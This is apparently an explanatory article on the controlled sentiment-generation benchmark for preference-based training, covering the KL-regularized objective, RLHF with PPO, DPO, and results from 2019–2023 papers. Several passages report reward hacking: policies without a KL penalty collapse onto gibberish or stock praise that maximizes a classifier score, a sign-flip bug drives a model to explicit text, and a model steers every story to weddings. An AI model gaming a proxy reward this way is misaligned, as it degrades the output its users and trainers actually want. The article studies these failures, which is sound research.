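# Testing preference-based alignment methods on controlled sentiment generation

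## The task, the objective and the two ways of training

Controlled sentiment generation is a small benchmark for algorithms that train a language model on preferences. The model receives the opening words of a text, usually a film review, and has to continue them in a positive tone. An automatic sentiment classifier scores the result. Researchers also use this classifier to label the better of two continuations when they build the training data. A team at OpenAI ran an early version, which *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) called a mock sentiment task. A Stanford group made a film-review version central to its argument for a new training method in *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023). *Direct Hidden-State Alignment* (2026) still uses the test and plots its results on the same two axes, sentiment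 reward and distance from the starting model.

The benchmark has stayed in use for so long because of those two axes. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) fits a reward model to people's preferences and then trains the language model to score well on it. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) trains the language model directly on the preferences, with no reward model and no reinforcement learning. In theory both methods optimize the same objective, and on this task, unlike most, it is possible to measure how close each comes to it.

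### One prefix, two continuations

The model card for Hugging Face's *GPT2-IMDB-pos*, a small GPT-2 language model that its maker tuned on reviews from the film site IMDb, shows two continuations of the opening "I love John's work". The one produced before sentiment training starts "but I actually have to write language as in" and gets a score of −1.90 from the classifier. The one produced after sentiment training starts "and I hereby recommend this film" and gets 4.16. A researcher can turn the two into a preference pair without anyone reading them, by marking the higher-scoring continuation as preferred and the other as dispreferred.

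The opening is called the prefix, and it is often very short. Rafailov and colleagues used prefixes of two to eight tokens, where a token is a word or a piece of one. *Is Reinforcement Learning (Not) for Natural Language Processing* (2022) gave the model up to 64 tokens of a review and asked for 48 more, while Ziegler and colleagues used excerpts of 32 to 64 tokens from books and asked for 24 more.

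The score also takes several forms. Hugging Face's *Tune GPT2 to generate positive reviews*, a tutorial that many later experiments resemble, uses the classifier's raw output for the positive class, which has no fixed upper or lower limit. For example, "this movie was really bad!!" gets −2.73 and "this movie was really good!!" gets 2.56. Other experiments use the classifier's probability that the text is positive, which stays between 0 and 1, or the log-odds of that probability. In each case, the experimenters define this score as the ground-truth reward, which training is supposed to increase.

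Using a classifier's score as the true reward avoids several problems with human preferences. With human preferences, the true reward is hidden, and researchers have only noisy choices to work from. On four-way comparisons for sentiment and summarization, Ziegler and colleagues agreed with one another about 60% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing, and they agreed with their hired labellers on sentiment only 38% of the time. If a model trained on such labels performs poorly, the fault could lie with the labels, the reward model or the training algorithm. A classifier gives the same answer every time and can score any number of new outputs. Rafailov and colleagues give this as the reason they could compute a full reward curve for sentiment, whereas for summarization and dialogue they used win rates, with GPT-4 choosing between two outputs.

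The drawback is that "better" now means "more positive according to this classifier", so a dull or formulaic review can get full marks. The benchmark relies on its second axis to keep the writing sensible.

### The objective and its best possible policy

A language model assigns a probability to every possible continuation y of a prefix x, by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens one after another. Seen this way it is a policy, written π(y|x). Training starts from a reference model, π_ref, which is usually a general model that the researchers have first fine-tuned on ordinary reviews, good and bad. The distance between the two is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

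KL(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ_y π(y|x) · log [ π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ]

To estimate the divergence, one draws many continuations from the policy, takes the logarithm of how many times likelier each is under the policy than under the reference model, and averages the results. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. The divergence is zero only when the two distributions are identical, and one nat means that a typical output has become about 2.7 times likelier. Most of the experiments sum the divergence over the whole continuation. *Direct Hidden-State Alignment* reports it per token, with values around 0.03, so its numbers cannot go on the same plot as those of the older papers.

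The objective weighs reward against this distance:

J(π) = E[ r(x,y) ] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here E is the average over prefixes and over the policy's own outputs, and β is a price, the amount of reward the policy must gain to justify one nat of movement. (The divergence, too, is an average over prefixes.)

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) point out in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* that, without a KL penalty, reward maximization has a trivial solution in which the policy puts all probability on the single highest-scoring text. Better exploration or a perfect reward function would not help, because the optimum would still be a single text. Ziegler and colleagues list three purposes for the KL term. It keeps the outputs varied, it keeps the policy in the region where a learned reward is still accurate, and in style tasks it forms part of the task itself, because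 the labellers judge only style and nothing else rewards coherence or staying on topic.

One can solve for the best policy exactly. The derivation takes a few lines, and nearly everything else about the benchmark follows from it. For a single prefix, move the KL term inside the average:

J(π) = E_π[ r(x,y) − β log ( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) ]

Now define a new distribution by reweighting the reference model:

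π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp( r(x,y)/β ) / Z(x)

where Z(x) is the sum of π_ref(y|x) · exp( r(x,y)/β ) over all continuations, the number that makes the probabilities add up to one. Taking logarithms gives r(x,y) = β log ( π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) + β log Z(x). Put this in place of r above, and the reference model drops out:

J(π) = β log Z(x) − β · KL(π ‖ π*)

Z(x) does not depend on the policy, so the only term left to optimize is a divergence. It is never negative and equals zero only when π = π*, so π* is the unique optimum. Rafailov and colleagues prove this the same way and credit the result to earlier work.

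The formula multiplies each continuation's probability under the reference model by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward. Two continuations with equal reward keep the same ratio of probabilities, so the optimal policy retains the reference model's grammar and range of subjects. A continuation with zero probability under the reference model stays at zero, whatever its reward. Korbak and colleagues interpret the equation as Bayes' rule, with the reference model as the prior, the exponentiated reward as the evidence and π* as the posterior.

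### A worked example with two outcomes

Suppose that half of the reference model's outputs are positive and half negative, and that the reward is 1 for a positive output and 0 for a negative one. At β = 1 the positive half gets the weight 0.5 × e = 1.36 and the negative half keeps 0.5. Dividing by the total, 1.86, makes the optimal policy 73% positive. For a share q of positive outputs the divergence is q · ln(q/0.5) + (1−q) · ln((1−q)/0.5), because nothing changes within either half. Lower prices buy more:

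| β | Positive outputs under the optimal policy | KL divergence (nats) | Reward minus β × KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 0.11 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 88% | 0.33 | 0.72 |
| 0.2 | 99% | 0.65 | 0.86 |

None of these policies produces only positive outputs. At β = 1 this is not a training failure, because an all-positive policy would score lower on the objective than the untouched reference model. It would earn a reward of 1 but incur a penalty of 0.69, for a score of 0.31, while the reference model scores 0.5. Ranked by reward alone, the all-positive policy would come out ahead.

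When half of the reference model's outputs are positive, 0.69 nats is the smallest divergence from it that a policy producing only positive outputs can have. The simplest such policy is a filtered version of the reference model, which discards the negative outputs and scales up the probabilities of the positive ones by 1/p, where p is the share of positive outputs under the reference model. For any policy that produces only positive outputs, the divergence from the reference model equals the divergence from the filtered model plus −ln p. The divergence from the filtered model cannot be negative, so the total is at least −ln p nats, and the filtered model achieves exactly that. This minimum is 0.69 when p = 0.5 and would be 4.6 if only one output in a hundred were positive. Korbak and colleagues describe the same filtered distribution as the natural target when a requirement is yes-or-no,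 such as never swearing.

A policy can also easily diverge from the reference model by far more than the minimum. For example, a policy might always write the same glowing sentence, which the reference model would write once in a million tries. Its reward is 1, the same as the filtered model's, but its divergence is ln(1,000,000), or 13.8 nats.

### The frontier as a ceiling

Each trained policy can be plotted as a point showing its average reward and its KL divergence from the reference policy. Researchers train a method several times with different settings of β, or of whatever else limits this divergence, and draw the best reward it reaches at each level of divergence. This curve is the method's reward-KL frontier. A higher curve means more reward for the same divergence. A single point proves little because a method can always gain reward by letting the policy diverge further, as Rafailov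 and colleagues note in explaining why they report both quantities.

The policies π* for all values of β trace a frontier of their own, and no method can rise above it. The reason is already in the last line of the derivation. A divergence from π* cannot be negative, so for every policy

average reward ≤ β · KL(π ‖ π_ref) + β log Z

with log Z averaged over prefixes. On the plot, the right-hand side is a straight line with slope β, and it touches the optimal frontier at exactly one point, π*. In the worked example the line for β = 1 is KL + 0.62. At 0.11 nats it caps the reward at 0.73, which is what the optimal policy gets. The argument never mentions how anyone produced the policy. It covers PPO, DPO, filtering and methods that nobody has invented yet.

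The ceiling is specific to one reward and one reference model. A classifier's probability and its log-odds rank texts in the same order but give different optimal policies. A 0-or-1 reward offers no further gain beyond the floor of −ln p, while log-odds keep rising as a mildly pleased review becomes an ecstatic one. If a published curve seems to lie above the optimum, either the two curves use different rewards or divergences, or one of the estimates is inaccurate.

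The ceiling is hard to estimate because Z(x) sums over every possible text. GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, so there are about 10^113 possible continuations of 24 tokens. Ziegler and colleagues sampled a large number of continuations from the reference model and reweighted them by exp(r/β). This works close to the reference model but requires too many samples farther away. At 10 nats, the optimal policy typically produces text that is about 22,000 times likelier under it than under the reference model, so a sample from the reference model will contain very little of that text. In the range where Ziegler and colleagues could estimate the ceiling, their trained policies fell clearly short of it at the usual length of training.

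### The RLHF route: a reward model, then PPO

RLHF approximates π* in stages. The researchers fine-tune a model on ordinary text from the domain and freeze a copy as the reference model. For each prefix, they sample two or more continuations from the reference model, and a labeller (here the classifier) marks the preferred one.

To get from choices to a reward, they need an assumption about how the two are related. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, which makes the chance of preferring one continuation depend only on the difference in reward:

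P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ( r(x,y₁) − r(x,y₂) ), where σ(u) = 1/(1 + e^(−u))

If the scores on the Hugging Face model card were the rewards, then under Bradley–Terry the recommendation of John's work would be preferred to the grumble 99.8% of the time, because their scores differ by 6.06. On the same card, two continuations of "I'd never seen a" have closer scores. "Heavier, woodier example of Victorian" scores 3.30 and "film of this caliber" scores 4.16, so the second would be preferred only about 70% of the time. *Doubly Robust Alignment for Large Language Models* (2025) converts log-odds into preference probabilities in this way to label pairs, whereas Rafailov and colleagues marked the higher-scoring continuation as preferred.

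The learned reward model is typically a copy of the reference model with a new last layer that outputs one number. Training adjusts it to make the observed choices as probable as possible. With y_w for the preferred and y_l for the dispreferred continuation, that means minimizing the average of

−log σ( r_φ(x,y_w) − r_φ(x,y_l) )

where r_φ is the network's output. Only differences enter. Adding 10 to the reward of every continuation of a given prefix would leave the loss unchanged, so the data cannot fix the overall level, and researchers often shift the scores to an average of zero.

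Next comes the policy. It produces text by sampling discrete tokens, so one cannot simply differentiate the reward with respect to the network's weights. Reinforcement learning gets round this by trial and error, and the standard choice is Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, developed on simulated robots and Atari games. The policy writes a batch of continuations, and each gets the reward

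R(x,y) = r_φ(x,y) − β log ( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) )

The average of this quantity over the policy's own samples is J, with the learned reward in place of the true one. A second network output, the value function, predicts how much reward to expect from each point in the text onward. The advantage is the reward that followed minus the value function's prediction. PPO makes tokens with a positive advantage more likely and tokens with a negative advantage less likely.

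Large updates are risky because the samples come from a slightly earlier version of the policy. PPO therefore takes the ratio of a token's new probability to its probability when sampled and clips it, commonly at 0.8 and 1.2. Once a good token has become 1.2 times as likely, raising its probability further doesn't improve the objective in that round. On seven simulated robotics tasks, Schulman and colleagues measured an average normalized score of 0.82 with this clipping and −0.39 with no limit on the policy change, on a scale where a random policy scores 0. Clipping is still part of the standard description of PPO for language models, as in *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models* (2026), which aims to replace it.

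The clip limits how far the policy moves in one round, but over many rounds the policy could still drift any distance from the reference model. The KL penalty in R measures that total distance. The 2017 paper also contains a KL penalty, but that one measures distance from the previous round's policy.

Ziegler and colleagues found that runs with the same β but different random seeds could end at different KL divergences, which made them hard to compare. They therefore set a target divergence and adjusted β by at most 2% per step, raising it when the divergence was above the target and lowering it when the divergence was below. As a result, a frontier for PPO may come from runs with different KL targets, while the frontier for DPO comes from runs with different β values.

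PPO needs the policy, the frozen reference model, the reward model and the value function together, and it needs newly generated text at every step. It can fail in two ways, because the reward model can fail to match the classifier's scores and PPO can stop short of the best policy for the reward it is given. In the sentiment task, researchers can remove the first problem by giving PPO the classifier's score directly, a variant they call PPO-GT, for ground truth. The Hugging Face tutorial does the same thing, though it doesn't use that name. It loads one copy of GPT-2 to train and another to measure the divergence, and it feeds the classifier's output directly to PPO.

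### The DPO route: a loss on the policy itself

DPO starts from the equation that came up halfway through the derivation of the optimum:

r(x,y) = β log ( π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) + β log Z(x)

Any reward function can be written as the sum of two terms: β times the log of the ratio between its optimal policy's probability and the reference model's, and a term that depends only on the prefix. In the worked example, where β = 0.5 and the optimal policy is 88% positive, the first term is 0.5 × ln(0.88/0.5) = 0.28 for positive outputs and 0.5 × ln(0.12/0.5) = −0.72 for negative ones. Adding the second term, 0.72, gives the original rewards of 1 and 0.

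On its own the equation is of little use, because nobody can compute Z(x). But Bradley–Terry needs only the difference between two rewards, and both continuations in a preference pair share a prefix. Subtract one from the other and β log Z(x) cancels:

r(x,y_w) − r(x,y_l) = β log ( π*(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x) ) − β log ( π*(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x) )

Every quantity on the right is a probability that a language model can report. Rafailov and colleagues therefore put the policy under training, π_θ, in the place of π*, and used the reward-model loss from the RLHF route on it directly:

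L_DPO = −E[ log σ( β log ( π_θ(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x) ) − β log ( π_θ(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x) ) ) ]

This is an ordinary classification loss. Each training step computes the probabilities of two continuations under two models and adjusts the policy, with no sampling, value function or separate reward network. The quantity β log ( π_θ(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) serves as an implicit reward, which explains the paper's subtitle, "Your Language Model is Secretly a Reward Model". Leaving out the prefix term loses nothing, because two reward functions that differ only by a term depending on the prefix predict the same preferences and have the same optimal policy. Rafailov and colleagues prove that each family of reward functions that differ only in this way contains exactly one member of the implicit form.

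The gradient shows what an update does. Write r̂ for the implicit reward. Training moves the weights in the direction

β · σ( r̂(x,y_l) − r̂(x,y_w) ) · [ ∇ log π_θ(y_w|x) − ∇ log π_θ(y_l|x) ]

averaged over pairs. The bracket raises the probability of the preferred continuation and lowers that of the other. The factor in front decides how hard. At the start the policy equals the reference model, all implicit rewards are zero, and every pair has a weight of 0.5. Once the policy ranks a pair correctly by a margin of 3, the weight falls to 0.05 and the pair has almost no further influence. A pair that it ranks wrongly by the same margin has a weight of 0.95. (The paper's appendix prints this factor with the sign reversed; the version in its main text is right.) The weighting matters in practice. A baseline that raised preferred and lowered dispreferred continuations without it ended up, on a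 summarization task, repeating the word "when" over and over.

Since DPO and RLHF share an objective, they would reach the same policy under ideal conditions: preferences that follow Bradley–Terry, unlimited pairs that cover everything the reference model might write, and a network flexible enough to represent π*. Real experiments don't fully meet any of these conditions. DPO trains on a fixed set of pairs and gets no feedback on text that the policy begins to produce later, whereas PPO scores the policy's current output at every round. The choice of pairs also matters. *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (Han, Goyal and Ma, 2026) proves upper and lower bounds on how far a DPO policy falls short of the optimum, and both depend on which continuations the labeller compared.

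Theory alone does not determine which method should come closer to the ceiling on a given budget. In the 2023 film-review experiment, DPO's frontier lay above PPO-GT's, even though PPO-GT had the true reward and needed no preference pairs. If both curves measure the same reward and the same divergence, PPO-GT must have stopped well short of the best policy for that reward.

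## Simulated sentiment labels before DPO, 2019 to 2022

In 2019, Ziegler and colleagues ran the experiment that started this line of work. They wanted to train language models on human judgments, but first tested their method on a mock sentiment task, where a classifier replaced the human judges and the reward was known exactly. PPO fell short of the best possible policy on this reward.

### A classifier in place of the labelers

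The team trained a small six-layer classifier to tell positive Amazon product reviews from negative ones, using equal numbers of each. The reward was the classifier's log-odds that a text is positive. A reward of 0 means the classifier is undecided, 2 means it gives the text an 88% probability of being positive, and 8 means 99.97%.

The texts to be continued came from a different domain, the novels in BookCorpus. The team fine-tuned a 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2 on these novels and had it continue short excerpts from them. The classifier scored each excerpt together with its continuation, so every score depended partly on words the policy could not change.

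For each query, the simulated labeler saw four continuations and always picked the one with the highest score. The reward model was fitted with a four-way version of Bradley–Terry:

P(pick y_b) = exp( r_φ(x,y_b) ) / Σ_i exp( r_φ(x,y_i) )

With two options, this is the logistic formula again. A labeler who never errs does not fit it exactly, because no finite reward gap predicts a choice with certainty. Training on such labels keeps widening the gap, and the labels contain no information about how wide it should be. Ziegler and colleagues rescaled the learned reward to have mean 0 and variance 1 over the reference model's outputs. The same β can therefore let the policy move a different distance from the reference model with the learned reward than with the classifier's log-odds.

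To compare the two fairly, the team held the divergence near a fixed target by adjusting β. The controller that did this follows two equations, with e for the relative error:

e = clip( (KL − KL_target) / KL_target, −0.2, 0.2 )

β_new = β · (1 + 0.1 · e)

If the target is 8 nats, a divergence of 8.4 nats gives an error of 0.05 and raises β by 0.5%. A divergence of 12 nats gives an error of 0.5, but the clip reduces it to 0.2, so β rises by 2%. At this maximum rate β takes 35 steps to double, so one noisy batch has little effect on it. The run has no fixed objective until β settles, which is a drawback, but its final reward and divergence still make a valid point on the frontier plot.

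With a target of 8 nats and five random seeds per setting, PPO with a reward model trained on 20,000 to 60,000 queries achieved nearly as much reward as PPO with direct access to the classifier. The direct runs, later called PPO-GT, used the true score of all two million continuations that the policy generated during training. Early in training, the runs with a learned reward sometimes improved faster than the direct ones, as earlier researchers had also seen in simulated environments. With that many labels, using a learned reward model reduced the final reward very little, so most of the remaining shortfall had to come from PPO.

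### How far PPO fell short

The ceiling that Ziegler and colleagues estimated by reweighting samples is simple to compute. With N continuations of one prefix and weights w_i = exp(r_i/β), it is a weighted average of the rewards:

reward of π* ≈ Σ w_i r_i / Σ w_i

The divergence at that point follows from the same weights, by rearranging the equation for the optimal policy:

KL(π* ‖ π_ref) ≈ (reward of π*)/β − log( Σ w_i / N )

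Four continuations with log-odds of −2, 0, 1 and 3 have a plain average of 0.5. At β = 1, their weights are 0.14, 1, 2.72 and 20.09, the weighted average is 2.62 and the divergence is 0.83 nats. The continuation with log-odds of 3 has 84% of the weight. At much lower values of β it has nearly all of it, and the estimate levels off at a reward of 3 and a divergence of ln 4 (1.39 nats).

N samples cannot represent a divergence above ln N. Reaching 8 nats takes at least 3,000 continuations of every prefix, and a reliable estimate takes far more. The estimated ceiling also tends to be too low, because a limited sample misses the rare texts with very high scores. If a trained policy seems to beat that ceiling, the sample may just have been too small.

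After two million continuations, PPO fell short of this estimate by what Ziegler and colleagues call a "significant gap", which longer training largely closed. They show the gap in a plot but don't quantify it. The policies kept gaining reward at larger divergences, beyond the range the estimate covers.

PPO could thus get close to the ceiling on this task but hadn't finished training. A PPO frontier depends on the training budget as well as the algorithm, so if a rival method beats PPO by a modest margin, the reason may be that the PPO runs were too short.

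### What the policy did when the penalty failed

The same team also removed the KL penalty. The policy then reached an average score of about 8.0 by answering every excerpt with the same gibberish, which no reader would call positive. It included "These These These sound flowed instantly easily easily easily". Korbak and colleagues later derived this collapse onto a single text.

An entropy bonus, which rewards the policy for varied outputs, did not help. It produced different gibberish with the same average score. The bonus rewards variety whether or not the text resembles a story, unlike the KL penalty, which compares every output with a model trained on thousands of books.

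A bug during the work with human labelers showed that a KL penalty can keep text fluent without keeping it acceptable. A code change flipped the sign of the reward. According to Ziegler and colleagues, this would usually have produced incoherent text, but the same bug also flipped the sign of the KL penalty, so the model pursued negative sentiment while staying close to natural language. In terms of the formula for the optimum, training pushed the model toward π_ref(y|x) · exp(−r/β). The labelers had instructions to give very low ratings to sexually explicit text, so the model soon wrote nothing else, even when the opening was innocent. The researchers were asleep and discovered the problem only when training had finished.

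A better-known story about sentiment training rests on weaker evidence. *Mysteries of mode collapse*, a 2022 essay on the forum LessWrong, relays an anecdote from Paul Christiano, a co-author of the 2019 paper. OpenAI had accidentally trained a GPT model too hard against a reward model for positive sentiment, and its stories ended up at a wedding party whatever the prompt. The transition usually made sense, but in at least one case the model ended the story with a section break and began an unrelated one about a wedding.

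The essay's author introduces the account with "It was something like this", and the team had tried only prompts from fiction. As far as Christiano knew, nobody at OpenAI investigated further. The essay does not tie the incident to a particular run in the 2019 paper. It carries a prominent correction because its main subject, the model text-davinci-002, turned out not to have been trained with RLHF, but the wedding anecdote concerns a different model. One would expect this behavior from a reward model that gives weddings a higher probability of being positive than any other happy event, since a wedding is then the highest-scoring continuation of every story.

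Standard measures of variety could miss a failure of this kind. A comment under a later LessWrong post, *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode collapse*, compares this to chess, where a grandmaster facing a mediocre player may have many equally good moves that all lead to victory. Similarly, the wedding model might have been about as unpredictable as any other from one token to the next.

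### People against the classifier

After the mock task, Ziegler and colleagues collected real labels for "positive and happy" continuations and trained a larger, 774-million-parameter GPT-2 at a target of 10 nats. They then compared models on 1,024 excerpts at a time, using the majority vote of three labelers for each excerpt.

The model trained on 5,000 human comparisons beat the untrained one on 88% of excerpts (86% in the paper's introduction). Labelers preferred the model trained on human feedback to the one trained on the classifier's score in 77% of contexts, a result that is more informative about the benchmark.

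The samples suggest why. After a passage about a local politician, the classifier-trained model wrote: "I love that story. You should read it again." This reads like a product review and is out of place in the middle of a novel. Given a scene at a police station, the model trained on human feedback described the constable waving the visitors in, "his eyes twinkling as he listened to their tales". The labelers had instructions to consider the mood of the characters and the narrator, which training a network on Amazon reviews had not required.

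The 77% probably overstates the human-trained model's advantage somewhat, because the judges worked for the same company as the people who supplied its training labels and followed the same instructions. The paper calls this kind of evaluation "perilous" because it shows that a model has fitted its labelers without showing that the labelers measured the right thing. Even so, three to one is a wide margin, and a method that raises the classifier's score does not necessarily make its text seem happier to readers.

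Additional human labels made little difference. The model trained on 5,000 comparisons won 48% of the time against one trained on 20,000. These figures are not directly comparable with the 20,000 to 60,000 queries of the mock task, so they don't show that people are more efficient teachers than a classifier. The human evaluation had people choose between the outputs of a large model, while the mock task measured how closely a small model approached the reward of direct PPO.

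The team also tested whether people needed to label new outputs as the policy changed. In the offline version, people rated only continuations by the starting model. In the online version, they also rated the current policy's outputs during training, and the team retrained the reward model 19 times. The two versions tied on sentiment, 50% to 50%. On vivid description, the other style task, the online version won 52% to 48%.

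The results for summarization were different. For TL;DR, a set of Reddit posts, the paper gives the online model's win rate over the offline one as 71% in its introduction but 64% in its table of human evaluations, and does not explain the difference. For news articles, the table gives 65%. Training runs varied a good deal and were expensive to repeat with human labelers, so neither the 64% nor the 71% is very reliable as a precise figure, but both favor the online model.

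Ziegler and colleagues suggest that the style tasks need very little data because language models can learn to recognize sentiment from a few labeled examples. Labels on the starting model's outputs are enough for sentiment, so the task is an easy test for any method that works from a fixed data set. However, the tie between the offline and online versions doesn't show that fixed data is enough for DPO, because even in the offline version the reward model kept scoring new text from PPO, and only the human labels were fixed.

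### What depended on the code

The paper omits many details that the experiment depended on. Hugging Face's *The N Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2023), which Huang, Liu and Von Werra (2024) later presented in the ICLR blog track, rebuilt OpenAI's 2019 code in a newer framework. Its learning curves on the style tasks were nearly identical to the original's.

Running the original code for comparison was difficult. Part of OpenAI's data was corrupted or lost, so the team used similar public data sets, and the old code ran on only one configuration of eight graphics processors, which a single cloud provider offered. Because both versions ran on the substitute data, the matching curves confirm that the new code does what the old code does, but they are weaker evidence about the exact numbers from 2019.

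Ziegler and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 0.7, which sharpens the distribution in favor of likely tokens. They built this into the reference model by dividing its raw outputs by 0.7 before turning them into probabilities. When Hugging Face left out the division in an informal test, the KL divergence rose faster than expected and performance got worse. The 8 nats of KL divergence in the mock task are therefore measured from a sharpened GPT-2 and aren't directly comparable to values measured from the ordinary one.

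Padding was another source of error. Excerpts vary in length, so the code filled the shorter ones up to a fixed length with a dummy token. The position numbers of the real tokens must skip this padding, or the model gives the same text different probabilities, which changes the log-ratios between policy and reference. Hugging Face's text-generation function already makes this correction, and when the team also passed in corrected positions, generation collapsed.

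In the original code, the policy always wrote exactly 24 tokens, even after producing the end-of-text marker, so eight nats over a whole continuation is a third of a nat per token. In the tasks with human labelers, a continuation with no period between tokens 16 and 24 got a fixed reward of −1, regardless of its sentiment. Rewards were scaled to mean 0 and variance 1, so this penalty put the continuation one standard deviation below the average output, and PPO therefore also trained the policy to finish its sentences.

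A log in the project's code repository, *lm human preference details*, records a score of 3.29, a KL term of 11.87 and a total reward of 1.51 for one continuation, about a blonde girl pulling a face. These values imply a β of 0.15 (3.29 − 0.15 × 11.87 = 1.51). The penalty for distance from the reference model therefore cancelled more than half of the score. If the team had skipped the rescaling and the raw scores had been twice as large, the same β would have produced a penalty half as large relative to the score.

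### The move to film reviews

Most later experiments dropped the novels. The tutorial on positive film reviews in Hugging Face's TRL library used IMDb instead. Both its language model and its classifier had been tuned on film reviews, so the classifier was now scoring the kind of text it had been trained on. The trlx library, which grew out of TRL, has a similar example. Such code made PPO baselines easy to obtain, and Rafailov and colleagues compared DPO with two versions of PPO-GT, one of them an off-the-shelf implementation.

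*Is Reinforcement Learning (Not) for Natural Language Processing*, by Rajkumar Ramamurthy and colleagues, has the fullest set of measurements from this period. They built a library called RL4LMs and tested it on seven language tasks, including continuing IMDb reviews positively. For that task, they used the smallest GPT-2, with 25,000 reviews for training, 5,000 for validation and 5,000 for testing. The reward came from DistilBERT, a compact language model that was trained to classify the reviews.

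Ramamurthy and colleagues tested PPO and their own variant of it, Natural Language Policy Optimization (NLPO). They suspected that choosing from GPT-2's huge vocabulary at every step makes reinforcement learning unstable, so NLPO narrows the choice. A second copy of the policy, which lags a few updates behind, ranks the possible next tokens. While the policy generates its training text, NLPO keeps the most likely tokens until their probabilities add up to 90% and sets the probabilities of the rest to zero. With the threshold at 100%, NLPO masks nothing and is equivalent to PPO.

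The sentiment score runs from 0 to 1. Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token under the original GPT-2, so lower values mean more ordinary text. The last column gives the number of different word pairs divided by the total, so a low value means repetitive output. All values are averages over five seeds on the validation reviews.

| Training | KL target | Sentiment | Perplexity | Distinct word pairs |
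|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.489 | 32.2 | 0.294 |
| Supervised, positive reviews only | – | 0.539 | 35.5 | 0.312 |
| PPO | 0.02 | 0.546 | 33.1 | 0.297 |
| PPO | 0.05 | 0.594 | 33.8 | 0.286 |
| PPO | 0.1 | 0.602 | 33.8 | 0.278 |
| NLPO | 0.1 | 0.611 | 33.8 | 0.286 |
| PPO | no limit | 0.838 | 41.9 | 0.197 |
| NLPO | no limit | 0.858 | 41.4 | 0.201 |

Ramamurthy and colleagues conclude that NLPO does better than PPO on both sentiment and perplexity, but their table offers little support for this on the sentiment task. At a KL target of 0.1, the two differ by 0.009 in sentiment, with standard deviations of 0.012 and 0.023 across seeds. At a target of 0.05, PPO is ahead, 0.594 to 0.582. PPO also scored slightly higher when both methods started from the supervised model, 0.626 to 0.620. NLPO has a clearer lead in a separate set of runs, 0.637 to 0.605. The table clearly shows that the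 KL target has an effect many times larger than any difference between the algorithms.

Without the KL limit, the policies wrote stock phrases such as "I highly recommend this movie to all!", whatever the review had been about. This is much milder than the gibberish of 2019, and the runs were also much shorter, at 64,000 steps. If a step is one token, as in the paper's formal description of the task, that is about 1,300 continuations, compared with two million in the mock sentiment task. Short training would also help explain why the scores under a KL limit stayed so modest.

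Perplexity looks like a natural stand-in for the KL divergence, and it can mislead. When the reference model also computes the perplexity, the two are related by

KL per token = ln(perplexity) − entropy per token

where entropy measures how varied the policy's own choices are. A policy that always wrote the same sentence, with a perplexity of 20, would look more fluent than untrained GPT-2 at 32. Its entropy would be zero, though, and its divergence 3 nats for every token. The diversity columns catch some of what perplexity misses. For PPO without a limit, the number of word pairs that occur only once in all the generated text fell from about 47,600 to 31,200.

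The same team also tested how much the reward depends on labeled data. They trained the reward classifier on 2,000, 10,000 or 20,000 reviews, ran PPO against it, and scored the results with the classifier trained on the full dataset. PPO reached 0.598, 0.593 and 0.605, respectively. Supervised training on 10,000 positive reviews reached 0.539, so PPO did better with a reward trained on 2,000 reviews than supervised training did with five times as many. Ramamurthy and colleagues also read these runs as evidence that a better reward model gives a better policy. That is hard to see in the sentiment scores beyond 2,000 labels, because the differences are smaller than the variation between seeds. The lack of clear improvement fits the 2019 finding that sentiment is an easy reward to learn.

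The discount factor γ changes the objective that PPO optimizes. An earlier token's credit for the final reward is multiplied by γ for each token in between. Ziegler and colleagues used γ = 1, which gives every token full credit. In the film-review runs, PPO scored higher on sentiment with γ = 1 than with γ = 0.95 (0.651 against 0.605), but its perplexity was also higher (41.0 against 33.5), and Ramamurthy and colleagues recommend the discount. Their text gives 0.95 as the standard value, but their list of settings for the IMDb task has 0.99. When the model writes 48 tokens, the first token gets 9% of the final reward at 0.95 and 62% at 0.99.

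If PPO discounts rewards at all, it no longer maximizes the objective J, and the optimal policy π* from the formula is no longer its target. DPO has no discount setting because its loss treats each continuation as a whole. Comparing DPO with a PPO baseline that discounts rewards would therefore mix the effect of the algorithm with the effect of the objective.

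## The DPO paper's IMDb experiment, 2023

The best-known version of the film-review test takes up one plot, a few paragraphs and a short appendix in the DPO paper. Rafailov and colleagues found that DPO outperformed every other method, including PPO-GT, which trains on the same classifier score plotted on the vertical axis.

### From reviews to 150,000 pairs

The reference model was GPT-2-large, with 774 million parameters, fine-tuned on IMDb reviews. According to the paper's main text, this training continued until convergence on reviews from the training split, but according to the appendix, it lasted one epoch (a single pass) over a subset of the data. Anyone repeating the experiment has to choose between the two procedures, and the choice affects the plot because every KL divergence in it is measured from this model. A lightly tuned GPT-2 may still produce text that is not a review, so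 a policy has to move further from it to produce only positive reviews.

The prefixes were two to eight tokens long, the same range as in Hugging Face's tutorial, which used the smallest GPT-2 and a compact classifier. Rafailov and colleagues chose larger models because the "default ones", presumably the tutorial's, wrote low-quality text and gave "somewhat inaccurate" rewards. Their ground-truth reward came from siebert/sentiment-roberta-large-english, a public sentiment classifier. Human judgment entered the experiment once, because calling a classifier inaccurate requires some other idea of the right answer. After that, the experiment treated the new classifier's scores as correct by definition.

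For each of 25,000 prefixes, the team sampled four continuations from the reference model and scored each by its probability of being positive. The four continuations formed six pairs, and the higher-scoring continuation in each pair was labeled as preferred. This produced 150,000 preference pairs from 100,000 texts.

The six pairs from each prefix share four continuations, and ranking those four determines all six labels, so the data contain 25,000 rankings of four texts rather than 150,000 independent judgments. The best text is preferred in three pairs, the second-best in two and the third in one. If half of the reference model's continuations are positive, about three of the six pairs will compare two positive or two negative texts. The label in those pairs depends on which of two similar reviews the classifier scores slightly higher.

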